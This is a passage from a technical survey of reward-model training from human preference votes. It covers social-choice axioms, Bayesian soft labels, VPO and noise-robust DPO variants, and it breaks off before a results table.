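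Pareto optimality follows because, if every voter ranks A above B, any voter who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it. A therefore wins at least as often as B against every other response, and also wins their direct contest. In the table, c′ wins 7 votes and c wins 4, so free scores rank c′ above c. The majority condition fails, though, because two of the three voters prefer b′ to c′, but both responses win 7 votes and receive the same score.

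Suppose the reward must be linear, a weighted sum of the two features, as it is when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only the last layer. Without the near-copies, two voters in three prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, so the best fit spaces the three responses evenly, with gaps of about 0.47. Since a and b differ only in the first feature, by 1, that feature gets a weight of 0.47. But b exceeds c by 1 in both features, and its lead over c should also be 0.47. The first feature already accounts for that whole lead, so the second gets a weight of zero.

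Adding the near-copies moves the weights only slightly, to about 0.43 and 0.07. Compared with c, response c′ has 0.1 less of the first feature and 0.05 more of the second, so its reward is about 0.04 lower. The fitted model predicts that 49% of voters prefer c′, although all of them do.

The voters all rank c′ above c, but for different reasons. Voters 1 and 2 give the second feature four times the weight of the first, so for them the small gain in the second outweighs the small loss in the first. (The paper's printed weights for this group are equal, which would put c above c′; a ratio of four gives the ranking the proof needs.) Voter 3 dislikes the first feature, and c′ has less of it. Fitting one set of weights to all their disagreements produces a compromise that matches neither reason.

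The failure comes from the loss rather than the features, because the weights of voters 1 and 2 would have ranked c′ above c and agreed with the majority on every pair, but minimising the loss led to other weights. Ge and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any loss that is convex and never decreases as the model's error grows, provided it rewards getting a pair right at all. Strictly convex losses fail too, including squared errors like the one in IPO, so capping the target does not protect the order. More votes would not help either, since the proof already assumes that the developer has every voter's complete ranking.

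### Why a small comparison loses

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a single voter in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, an annotator values accuracy twice as much as detail. Compared with response B, response A has 1 unit more detail, while response C has 0.1 units less detail and 0.1 units more accuracy. So the annotator ranks A first, C second and B last.

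If the weights can grow without limit, training can satisfy all three labels by finding weights that give this order and scaling them up. Suppose instead that the developer fixes the size of the weights so that their squares add up to one. A differs from B and C by about one unit of detail, while B and C differ from each other by only a tenth of a unit in each feature. Weight on detail therefore reduces the loss far more than weight on accuracy. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, about 0.998 against 0.06, and ranks B above C.

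Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed size as a budget, which goes mostly to comparisons that are common or that involve responses with features far apart. Their example has only one voter, who never disagrees with himself, so it needs an explicit limit. With several voters, disagreement itself limits the weights, since large weights are penalized wherever someone voted the other way. In the six-response table, c′ and c are about twenty times closer together than a and c, so the unanimous comparison between c′ and c has little influence.

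Regularising a reward model by limiting its weights stops hard labels from pushing the gaps between rewards to infinity. The result shows that the same limit can also make the model rank two responses in the wrong order.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward does not, in general, guarantee that the model respects a unanimous ranking. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, they place $d(d+1)+2$ responses so that the best fit is constrained near two of them and reverses the order on which all voters agree. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

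These theorems show that for a model of a given size, there is a dataset difficult enough to make it fail, and that dataset has to grow with the model. They do not show that a large network will fail on an ordinary dataset. A network that can fit every training pair separately can order every consistent set of labels correctly, but it then has the earlier problem that no finite gap minimises the loss. Reversals on the training data occur in models that are small relative to their data or deliberately restrained.

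### Features that change during training

Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too, which is why Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case. The linear model would be a poor guide if training always separated the features of responses that people distinguish.

There is evidence that distance still matters in fully trained networks. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) separates the size of a Bradley-Terry update into the prediction error, which ought to drive learning, and a factor that depends on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, Xie and colleagues found that updates grew steadily with this distance. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the closest representations and received the weakest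 updates. Such a pair might be two programs that differ by one fatal mistake, and competent annotators would agree on which is better.

Their remedy divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two representations, relative to a running average. With base models of two and three billion parameters, it raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. They measured accuracy on test pairs, not how often the model reversed unanimous votes, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often that mechanism breaks the axiom.

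Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, find that finer features recover information that coarse features lose by merging responses people can tell apart, but also expose more cycles. In a cycle, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce it. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

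This drawback affects predicted probabilities and majority preferences. It doesn't affect unanimous preferences, because these can't form a cycle when each voter's ranking is consistent, and the Borda argument holds even when majority preferences do form a cycle. A developer who only wants unanimous pairs in the right order therefore has little reason to worry about finer features.

### Repairing the order

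One apparent fix is the common practice of training on majority votes. Halpern and colleagues note that, with free scores, the Bradley-Terry model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the six-response example, this recovers the majority's whole ranking, with c′ above c.

With linear rewards, training on majority votes still satisfies the majority condition, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majority winners can guarantee Pareto optimality. Sometimes no linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one majority preference. Majority winners don't show whether a majority was narrow or unanimous, and whichever pair the rule reverses, there is a set of voters with the same majorities who are unanimous about that pair. A developer who wants to protect unanimous preferences therefore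 has to record which ones were unanimous.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule that uses this record. It fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous pair, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward on the same features.

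Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They represent each comparison as an arrow between the two responses' features. They prove that if the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the best linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for comparisons missing from the dataset. By symmetry, a voter's loss on such data depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to that voter's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a direction that all voters favour, turning them towards that direction would bring them closer to every voter's weights and lower every voter's loss, so they could not be the best fit.

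Real comparisons are much less uniform than this. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting or new data. Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy found a failure with uniform directions and unequal lengths. The majority condition fails even in the ideal setting, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If voters fall into two camps, the condition would force the reward to jump from one camp's weights to the other's as the split crosses 50%.

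In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (October 2026) take the data as given and let the reward deviate from linearity. They add a correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the voters rank the response at 1 first, then the one at 2, then the one at 0. No linear reward gives this order. If the feature has a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the score of the response at 1 gives the voters' order, since the scores become 0, 2.001 and 2.

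The total correction needed also measures how far the voters' preferences are from anything the features can express. It depends on the margin, the minimum gap the developer demands between two responses in a required order. With $m$ responses and a margin of $\eta$, the smallest total correction is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, so it can be small if the developer demands only a tiny margin.

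The corrections belong to particular responses, however, so only the linear part can score a new response, and choosing the smallest correction may leave that part bad. In an example with one voter and four responses, it produced a linear reward that reversed four of the six preferences, while flipping the sign of the weight would have reversed two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each pair that the linear part fails to order by the required margin.

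They tested this on rankings in which five people ordered four machine-written statements about a topic. On 500 topics, a linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. The linear part of the new method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. Both methods were fitted to these same preferences, and the reward had 768 weights for at most 3,000 pairs, so the rates don't establish how well either method orders new statements. They do show that the reversal of unanimous preferences in Ge and colleagues' theorem happens on real votes, though far less often than the reversal of divided ones.

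### Votes that stand in for voters

Pareto optimality is a condition on the complete set of voters, however that set is defined. A preference dataset holds only a few votes per pair, often from different people for different pairs, so unanimous labels can contradict one another. Suppose three people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and the developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair. Each label is unanimous because it has only one voter, but one time in three the labels form a cycle, and no reward can respect them all.

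Even without a cycle, a rule that respects every single-vote label also has to respect the mistaken and unusual ones. As votes accumulate, they show which option the majority prefers sooner than they show how large that majority is. If 80% of a population prefers A, five people drawn from it will all choose A about 33% of the time and all choose B about 0.03% of the time. Five matching votes are therefore strong evidence that A belongs above B, but they are also quite compatible with a fifth of the population disagreeing.

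The axiom fits better where the developer can consult every voter about every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy consider such a case, in which the voters are written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With three principles, three judgements per pair cover every voter, and if all three favour A over B, a reward that ranks B higher violates Pareto optimality itself.

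## The label as a small sample of people who may be divided

Developers can apply three written principles to every pair of responses, but they can't ask a whole population of users about each pair, so they ask a few people and hope they are typical. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on monitoring annotators, treats $p$ as the preference of the whole population and each label as one random draw from it. On this reading, a unanimous label means that everyone in a sample, usually a tiny one, happened to agree.

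### What agreeing votes rule out

If $n$ annotators are drawn independently from a population in which a share $p$ would choose A, they all choose A with probability $p^n$. A unanimous vote for A is therefore unlikely when $p$ is small. Statisticians usually rule out any $p$ that would produce such a vote less than 5% of the time. Setting $p^n=0.05$ gives the cut-off, $0.05^{1/n}$, which they call the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit.

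| Agreeing votes | Lower limit on $p$ | Chance of this result if $p=0.8$ | Chance if $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 51% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 11% | 0.1% |

At this standard, three agreeing votes don't rule out that most people prefer B. Showing that $p$ is at least 0.95 takes 59 agreeing votes, and showing that it is at least 0.99 takes 299. MultiPref has four votes per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. These limits apply only to the population the annotators came from, so ten agreeing contractors provide evidence only about contractors.

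A confidence limit considers one pair in isolation, but a developer also needs to know how often people disagree across the dataset. Suppose two datasets each have three votes per pair. In the first, people are evenly split on every pair, so about a quarter of the pairs are unanimous by chance. In the second, people never disagree, so every pair is unanimous. Three matching votes reflect real agreement only in the second dataset. Turning votes into a training target therefore requires an assumption about how $p$ varies across pairs, which is called a prior.

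### From votes to a training target

The simplest prior is uniform, so that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before anyone votes. After $n$ votes for A, Bayes' rule weights each value by $p^n$, the probability that it would have produced those votes. The average is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^n\,dp}=\frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

This is also the probability that the next annotator will choose A. The odds are $n+1$ to 1, so the implied reward gap is $\log(n+1)$, which is 0.69 after one vote, 1.39 after three and 2.40 after ten.

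The average is the right training target because the cross-entropy loss is linear in its target, so averaging the loss over all plausible values of $p$ gives the same result as computing it once at their average. But the average doesn't show how uncertain $p$ still is. With a uniform prior, three agreeing votes give a target of 0.8, but also a 6% chance that most people prefer B and a 19% chance that $p$ is above 0.95.

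The same formula works for split votes, with the number of votes for A in place of $n$ in the numerator. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, applied it to 1,200 items with three to six annotators each. Unanimous items in that study get targets between 0.80 and 0.88.

The uniform prior is one of the Beta($c,c$) priors, which are equivalent to starting with $c$ imaginary votes for each response. Both responses get the same number because their order is arbitrary. After $n$ agreeing votes, the estimate is $(n+c)/(n+2c)$ and the gap is $\log(1+n/c)$.

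| Prior | 1 vote | 3 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.1$: most pairs are one-sided | 0.92 (gap 2.40) | 0.97 (3.43) | 0.99 (4.62) |
| $c=1$: uniform | 0.67 (0.69) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.92 (2.40) |
| $c=10$: most pairs are nearly even | 0.52 (0.10) | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.67 (0.69) |

As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the estimate after a single vote approaches 1. A Bayesian who assumed in advance that people never disagree would therefore use a hard label.

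### Learning the prior from the dataset

With one vote per pair, the choice of prior moves the gap from 0.10 to 2.40, so the size of the gap depends far more on the prior than on the annotator. A developer can choose the prior by measuring how often annotators agree, because under any symmetric prior the estimate after one vote is the probability that a second annotator would agree with the first. The uniform prior assumes an agreement rate of two in three. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so one of their votes gives a target of 0.726, or a gap of 0.97. The matching Beta prior has a $c$ of about 0.61 and raises the target to 0.86 for three agreeing votes and 0.95 for ten. Measuring the agreement rate requires a second vote on at least some of the pairs.

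Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes. *DIAG* (2026), a method for generating preference pairs about mathematics, uses it to estimate how often each topic yields a usable pair. With $C$ successes in $N$ attempts, the estimate is $(C+\kappa\bar p)/(N+\kappa)$, where $\bar p$ is the success rate over all topics and $\kappa$ controls how strongly small samples are pulled towards it. For preference votes on responses in random order, the overall rate is 0.5 by construction, so the quantity to estimate from the dataset is $\kappa$, which equals $2c$.

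The main advantage of a learned prior is calibration. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove that a Bayesian estimate is perfectly calibrated if its model of how the votes arose is correct. Their proof concerns the probability that a label is true, but the same reasoning applies to the next annotator's vote. If the model is correct, further annotators would choose A 86% of the time among pairs with an estimate of 0.86. But this condition is hard to meet, and Singer and colleagues found that standard models of annotator behaviour were overconfident across 39 datasets with human labels.

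A single prior for the whole dataset is also crude. It gives one vote on the capital of France the same target as one vote on the necklaces, although almost any developer could guess that people would disagree more about the necklaces. A finer prior could vary by category of prompt or by individual pair. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) tested item-level priors on crowd-labelled images, using a trained model's prediction for each image as the prior and adding the crowd's answers one at a time. The estimates generally approached the full vote distribution faster than with a uniform prior.

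### VPO: training on the estimate

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, built a training method on this estimate, called Vote-based Preference Optimization. If the two responses received $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the target for the first is

$$\frac{v_1+c}{v_1+v_2+2c}$$

One example is a Reddit thread about cutting the sugar in recipes. With $c=1$, a comment with 101 votes against one with 9 gets a target of 0.91. A score of 15 to 14 gives 0.52, and 14 to 9 gives 0.60. Ordinary DPO uses a target of 1 for all three.

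The estimate can replace the hard label in either DPO or IPO. In DPO, it gives the reward gap a finite optimum, which is 2.32 for the 101-to-9 pair and 0.06 for the 15-to-14 pair. In IPO, it changes the target log-ratio from $1/(2\beta)$ to $(2t-1)/(2\beta)$, where $t$ is the estimate. At $\beta=0.1$, the two pairs have targets of 4.1 and 0.16 instead of 5. But if every pair has only one vote, the estimate is two thirds for every chosen response, so VPO softens all the labels by the same amount.

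The "votes" in the experiments don't fit the sampling theory very well. One dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, takes its votes from Reddit, where a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Readers vote on each comment separately, can upvote both, and may never see one of them, so a score of 101 to 9 doesn't mean that 110 people compared the two. The other dataset, UltraFeedback, has no human votes. GPT-4 scored each response, and Cho and colleagues converted a score of $s$ into $2^s$ votes, so a response that scores 8 beats one that scores 7 by 256 votes to 128. The experiments can show whether graded targets help, but they provide little evidence about samples of people.

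Cho and colleagues trained two models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's responses with those it gave before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained models won on 805 general prompts after training on the Reddit data, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

| Training method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 55.9 | 32.7 |
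| DPO, every label 0.9 | 51.6 | 35.0 |
| DPO, every label 0.7 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| DPO, VPO targets | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| IPO, hard labels | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| IPO, VPO targets | 56.5 | 51.7 |

With LLaMA, VPO beat DPO by almost 23 points, but a constant label of 0.7, which ignores the vote counts, achieved most of that gain. Using the vote counts added only about 3 points. With Pythia, constant labels made results worse, and VPO's lead over DPO was about one point. Adding VPO to IPO made almost no difference on these prompts. When Pythia was trained on UltraFeedback instead, VPO raised DPO's win rate on that dataset's own prompts from 50.1% to 57.4%. On the general prompts, plain DPO did slightly better after correcting for response length.

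Lowering the prior parameter $c$ from 1 to 0.3 cut Pythia's win rate from 57.1% to 49.1%, although it barely changed the targets, with the 14-to-9 pair moving from 0.60 to 0.61. I would expect such a small change to have little effect, so differences between training runs may account for much of the drop, and perhaps for some of VPO's advantage. The journal version, Cho, Park and Lee's *VPO* (2026), adds an application to reward models.

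### Pooling votes across similar pairs

These estimates treat each pair separately, but a neural network pools votes across similar pairs. If a thousand similar pairs have one vote each, and 800 of the votes favour the more detailed response, the network can learn a probability of 0.8. With enough data, and under the conditions of Sun and colleagues' convergence proof, a developer can therefore keep the hard labels, because their errors average out.

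*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares fitting logistic regression, a simple relative of the reward model, to individual votes and to majority votes. If the model correctly describes how people vote, fitting it to individual votes recovers the true probabilities, even with one vote per example. Fitting it to majority votes makes it too certain, overstating the gaps in log-odds by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters. When each voter chooses A with probability $p=0.8$, the majority of nine voters chooses A 98% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 3.9 instead of 1.39.

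Pooling also creates a problem for VPO. If the developer softens the thousand labels to two thirds before training, the 800 votes for the detailed response become targets of 0.67 and the other 200 become 0.33. The average target is 0.6, so the network learns a gap of 0.41, less than a third of the correct one. Even if all thousand votes had gone the same way, the network couldn't have learned a probability above 0.67. Softening suits a network that fits each pair separately, but pooling already accounts for the uncertainty in each vote, so doing both counts that uncertainty twice.

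*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how well networks pool in practice. They trained the language model Gemma 2 9B to predict the share of people who would prefer a response. The training data had 50,000 prompts with one vote each, cast by another language model playing randomly chosen characters, and predictions were rewarded according to their squared error. They prove that the best possible predictor under this reward reports the true share. On new prompts with ten votes each, the mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical prediction missed the share in those votes by about 0.28. Sampling error in the ten votes could explain a typical miss of at most 0.16. The model did better than one trained differently on a tenth as many prompts with ten votes each, but its predictions were still far from $p$.

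Repeated training on the same votes can make pooling worse. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on votes drawn from many people's answers. Drawing a new vote for each image on every pass gave a loss of 0.503 against the full distribution of answers. Keeping each vote for 50 passes raised the loss to 0.669, presumably because the network had time to fit the individual votes. A preference dataset with one vote per pair has no new votes to draw, although developers usually make far fewer passes over it.

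Pooling labels across comparisons helps only where pairs that look similar to the network have similar preference probabilities. Suppose a network can't distinguish two kinds of comparison between proofs. In one, a proof contains an error that nearly every reader catches, and the preference probability $p$ is 0.98. In the other, both proofs are correct and differ only in style, and $p$ is 0.6. If the two kinds are equally common, the network learns 0.79 for both, and more data of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. Cheng and colleagues find a related weakness when a model makes wrong assumptions about how people vote. Collecting more votes per example then largely stops helping a model fitted to individual votes identify the winner, while a model fitted to majority votes keeps improving.

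One vote per pair is not enough to tell whether this has happened. Suppose that in one world, 80% of people prefer the longer response in every pair. In another, everyone prefers the longer response in 80% of pairs and the shorter one in the rest, and nothing in the text predicts which. With one vote per pair, the two worlds produce the same data. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. If no input repeats, a method that gives valid confidence intervals for $p$ without assumptions cannot make them arbitrarily narrow, however much data it has. In the first world, a 95% interval would have to be at least 0.875 wide on average.

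A second vote on the same pair would help distinguish the two worlds, since two people agree 68% of the time in the first and always in the second. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that narrow intervals become possible again when inputs repeat often enough. Barber's result is a worst case, and real preferences surely have some regularity. Still, a developer who relies on single votes has to assume which pairs are alike, and can't confirm that assumption from the votes alone.

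A developer can combine pooling with per-pair estimates by using the network's prediction as the prior for each pair, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes for ordinary classification. Suppose the network predicts 0.8 from similar pairs, and the developer gives that prediction the weight of four votes. One vote for A raises the target to 0.84, and one vote for B lowers it to 0.64. If 80% of the votes are for A, the average target is still 0.8, so the double discount disappears. The prediction must come from a network that hasn't trained on the vote in question. To choose the prediction's weight, the developer must know how much $p$ varies among similar pairs, which again requires some pairs with more than one vote.

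### Divided people and undecided people

Even knowing $p$ exactly would not tell a developer whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. Suppose 80% of one population always chooses A and 20% always chooses B. In a second population, everyone is undecided and chooses A with probability 0.8. If the developer asks each person once, the votes have the same distribution in both populations. Asking the same person again could distinguish them.

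Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, assume the first kind of population, in which each annotator has a fixed ranking. They note that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same preference probabilities, so a developer who knows those probabilities for every pair still may not be able to identify the real groups. Their method therefore trains several reward models without trying to match them to real groups, and weights them so that the combined weight of the models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A.

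The difference affects whom the trained model serves. If the model always produces A, everyone in the undecided population gets the response they would usually choose, while the same fifth of the divided population gets the response they don't prefer every time.

Whether people are divided also matters for how much they gain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives each type of user a separate Bradley-Terry reward and proves that anonymous votes cannot reveal the average reward across types. For example, if everyone has a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of A, the probability $p$ that a random person votes for A is 0.8, and the average gap is 1.39. But $p$ is also 0.8 if 88% of people have a gap of 2.3 in favour of A and the other 12% have a gap of 20 in favour of B. The average gap is then about 0.4 in favour of B. If rewards aren't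 comparable between people, the average means little. But a developer who does want to maximise it cannot do so from anonymous votes, however many there are.

Mixing types also undermines the Bradley-Terry model used for pooling. Take three responses and two equally common types of user. The first type prefers A to B by a gap of 3 and is indifferent between B and C. The second is indifferent between A and B and prefers B to C by a gap of 3. Across the population, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted only to those two comparisons would add the two fitted gaps and predict that A beats C 88% of the time. But both types prefer A to C by a gap of 3, so A actually wins 95% of the time, and the model predicts more than twice as much dissent as there is. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent such a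 mixture.

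## The label as a true preference recorded with some chance of error

Annotators sometimes misread prompts, lose concentration or click the wrong box. Treating votes as a sample ignores these mistakes, because it takes each vote as the annotator's considered opinion. The noise reading assumes that people prefer one of the two responses and that a fraction ε of the labels, called the flip rate, record the opposite. On this reading, if two annotators disagree, one of them has made a mistake.

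Matching votes are much stronger evidence on this reading. If each annotator errs independently 10% of the time, three votes for A give a 0.999 probability that A is preferred, by the same arithmetic as for annotators who give evidence about a fact. The sampling estimate with a uniform prior was 0.80 after the same three votes. That estimate was the probability that a fourth annotator would choose A, whereas here the developer wants the model to learn the preference without the annotators' errors.

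### A constant chance of a slip

The Bradley-Terry model makes choices somewhat random, but the randomness disappears as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 7, it predicts that people will choose the lower-reward clip about once in a thousand comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because the chance of error "doesn't decay to 0" when one clip is far better. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this assumption means a flip rate of 5%. Their contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips at three to five seconds each, so a few mistakes on easy pairs seem likely.

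The 10% figure was apparently a guess. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues do not explain it, and estimates the rate from preference data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, also separates the two kinds of randomness. Its annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry, and the benchmark then flips a fixed share of their choices.

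Observed error rates include both random flips and errors from hesitation over close pairs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12% to 37% from an earlier study. Its simulated users mostly have error rates of 15% to 40%. Their flip rates never exceed 20%, but hesitation over close pairs and short-sightedness add further errors. A developer who used the observed rate as ε in a Bradley-Terry model would count the hesitation twice, because the model already accounts for it.

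Agreement rates can't distinguish differing preferences from labeling errors either. The rate among InstructGPT's labelers fits a population split 84 to 16 on every pair, but it fits equally well if everyone has the same preferences and 16% of labels are wrong.

### Three losses for one flip rate

For a single pair with one vote for A, let $g$ be the model's reward gap in favour of A. Researchers have put ε into the loss in three ways, with very different results.

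The most direct is the mixture likelihood. The record favours A either because A is preferred and the annotator recorded it correctly, or because B is preferred and the label flipped. The loss is therefore

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

This falls steadily as $g$ grows, so the best gap is still infinite. But a wrong label can add only a limited amount to the loss. At ε = 0.1 the loss is never more than 2.30, even if the model is certain of B, while the ordinary hard-label loss has no upper limit.

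Its slope shows why the gap keeps growing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this label is correct is

$$w=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)}$$

and the push on the gap is $w-\sigma(g)$, just as if the developer had used $w$ as a soft label. The odds of $w$ are $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times the model's own odds. At ε = 0.1, the target gap is therefore always 2.20 above the current one, and the model never reaches it. The belief behind this loss is that the label may be wrong, and that the model's prediction is evidence about whether it is.

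Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, ignores that evidence. It averages the ordinary losses for the two possible labels, with fixed weights:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$$

This loss is cross-entropy with a soft label of $1-\varepsilon$, which is called label smoothing. It is lowest at $g=\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1. By choosing that ε, the developer assigns 90% confidence to every label, whatever the model has learned from other pairs.

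Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, wanted a loss that equals the clean-label loss on average over random flips. Write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the ordinary losses when the label favours A and B. The corrected losses must satisfy

$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L_A+\varepsilon\hat L_B=L_A,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\hat L_B+\varepsilon\hat L_A=L_B$$

Solving these, and using the fact that $L_B=L_A+g$, gives

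$$\hat L_A=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_A-\varepsilon L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}=L_A-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,g$$

As the gap grows, $L_A$ approaches zero but the last term keeps falling, so the loss has no lower limit. Its slope tends to $-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is −0.125 at ε = 0.1. This has the same effect as setting a target probability of 1.125 for the chosen response, which no model can reach. Robust DPO exaggerates every label on the assumption that wrong labels on similar pairs will cancel the excess, so the target reflects a belief about the dataset rather than about this label.

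The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards at ε = 0.1.

| Current gap | Hard label | Mixture | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

If nothing ever contradicts the label, robust DPO is more aggressive than plain DPO, despite its name. Robust and conservative DPO are easy to confuse because their formulas differ mainly in one sign. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) labels the conservative loss as robust DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correct formula and suggests that ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. Over that range, conservative DPO would stop at gaps from 2.94 (ε = 0.05) down to 1.39 (ε = 0.2).

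### When similar pairs have conflicting labels

The ranking of the methods changes when a model pools many pairs it can't distinguish. Suppose the true probability of preferring A is 0.8 and 10% of labels flip. Then 74% of the recorded labels favour A, and the losses give these estimates.

| Loss | Fitted probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Mixture | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.69 | 0.81 |
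| Robust DPO | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The mixture loss and robust DPO both recover the true preference probability. Conservative DPO gives a worse estimate than no correction, because the flips have already pulled the share of labels favouring each response towards one half, and smoothing pulls it further. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the mixture and the conservative loss as biased, because neither equals the clean loss on average. This bias doesn't matter much for the mixture, since its minimum is still at the true probability.

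For robust DPO with $n$ comparisons and $d$ adjustable parameters, the error in the learned policy's parameters is provably at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Robust DPO therefore needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons to match DPO on clean data, or 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, that the policy depends on fixed features in a simple way, and that the reference policy's responses cover those features well.

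The proof also assumes bounded parameters, which bounds the reward gap. This assumption rules out the case where the gap on an uncontradicted pair grows without limit, and the constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the largest gap allowed. So the theorem supports robust DPO when labels overlap enough to correct one another, but gives little support when a large model can fit each label separately.

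### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier decided which continuation was more positive. They dropped near-ties, leaving 10,000 training pairs, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO had an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the conservative loss helped too, raising the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, while the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

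This task suits robust DPO unusually well because sentiment alone decides every comparison, which makes pooling easy, and the experimenters chose the flip rate themselves. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate is unknown, they tried four values and got the best accuracy at ε = 0.1. With Llama 2 7B, the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses then improved by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

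*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) handles wrong labels differently. It adds a bounded term proportional to $\sigma(-g)$ to the DPO loss. The push is then strongest near a gap of zero, and at the method's usual setting it drops to about a quarter of its peak on labels that the model firmly contradicts. *ROPO* also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each discarded prompt, it generates new responses, treats them as worse than the original ones, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

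Liang and colleagues prove that the same predictions minimize the added term at any flip rate below one half. A model minimizes the term by predicting the majority's choice with certainty, whether the true preference is 0.6 or 0.99, so the term tolerates noise by ignoring how strong the preference is. The researchers keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer predictions might avoid discrimination against minorities.

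The table gives their win rates for Mistral 7B with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 judged models trained on UltraFeedback against an older OpenAI model, and those trained on summaries of Reddit posts against the chosen summaries.

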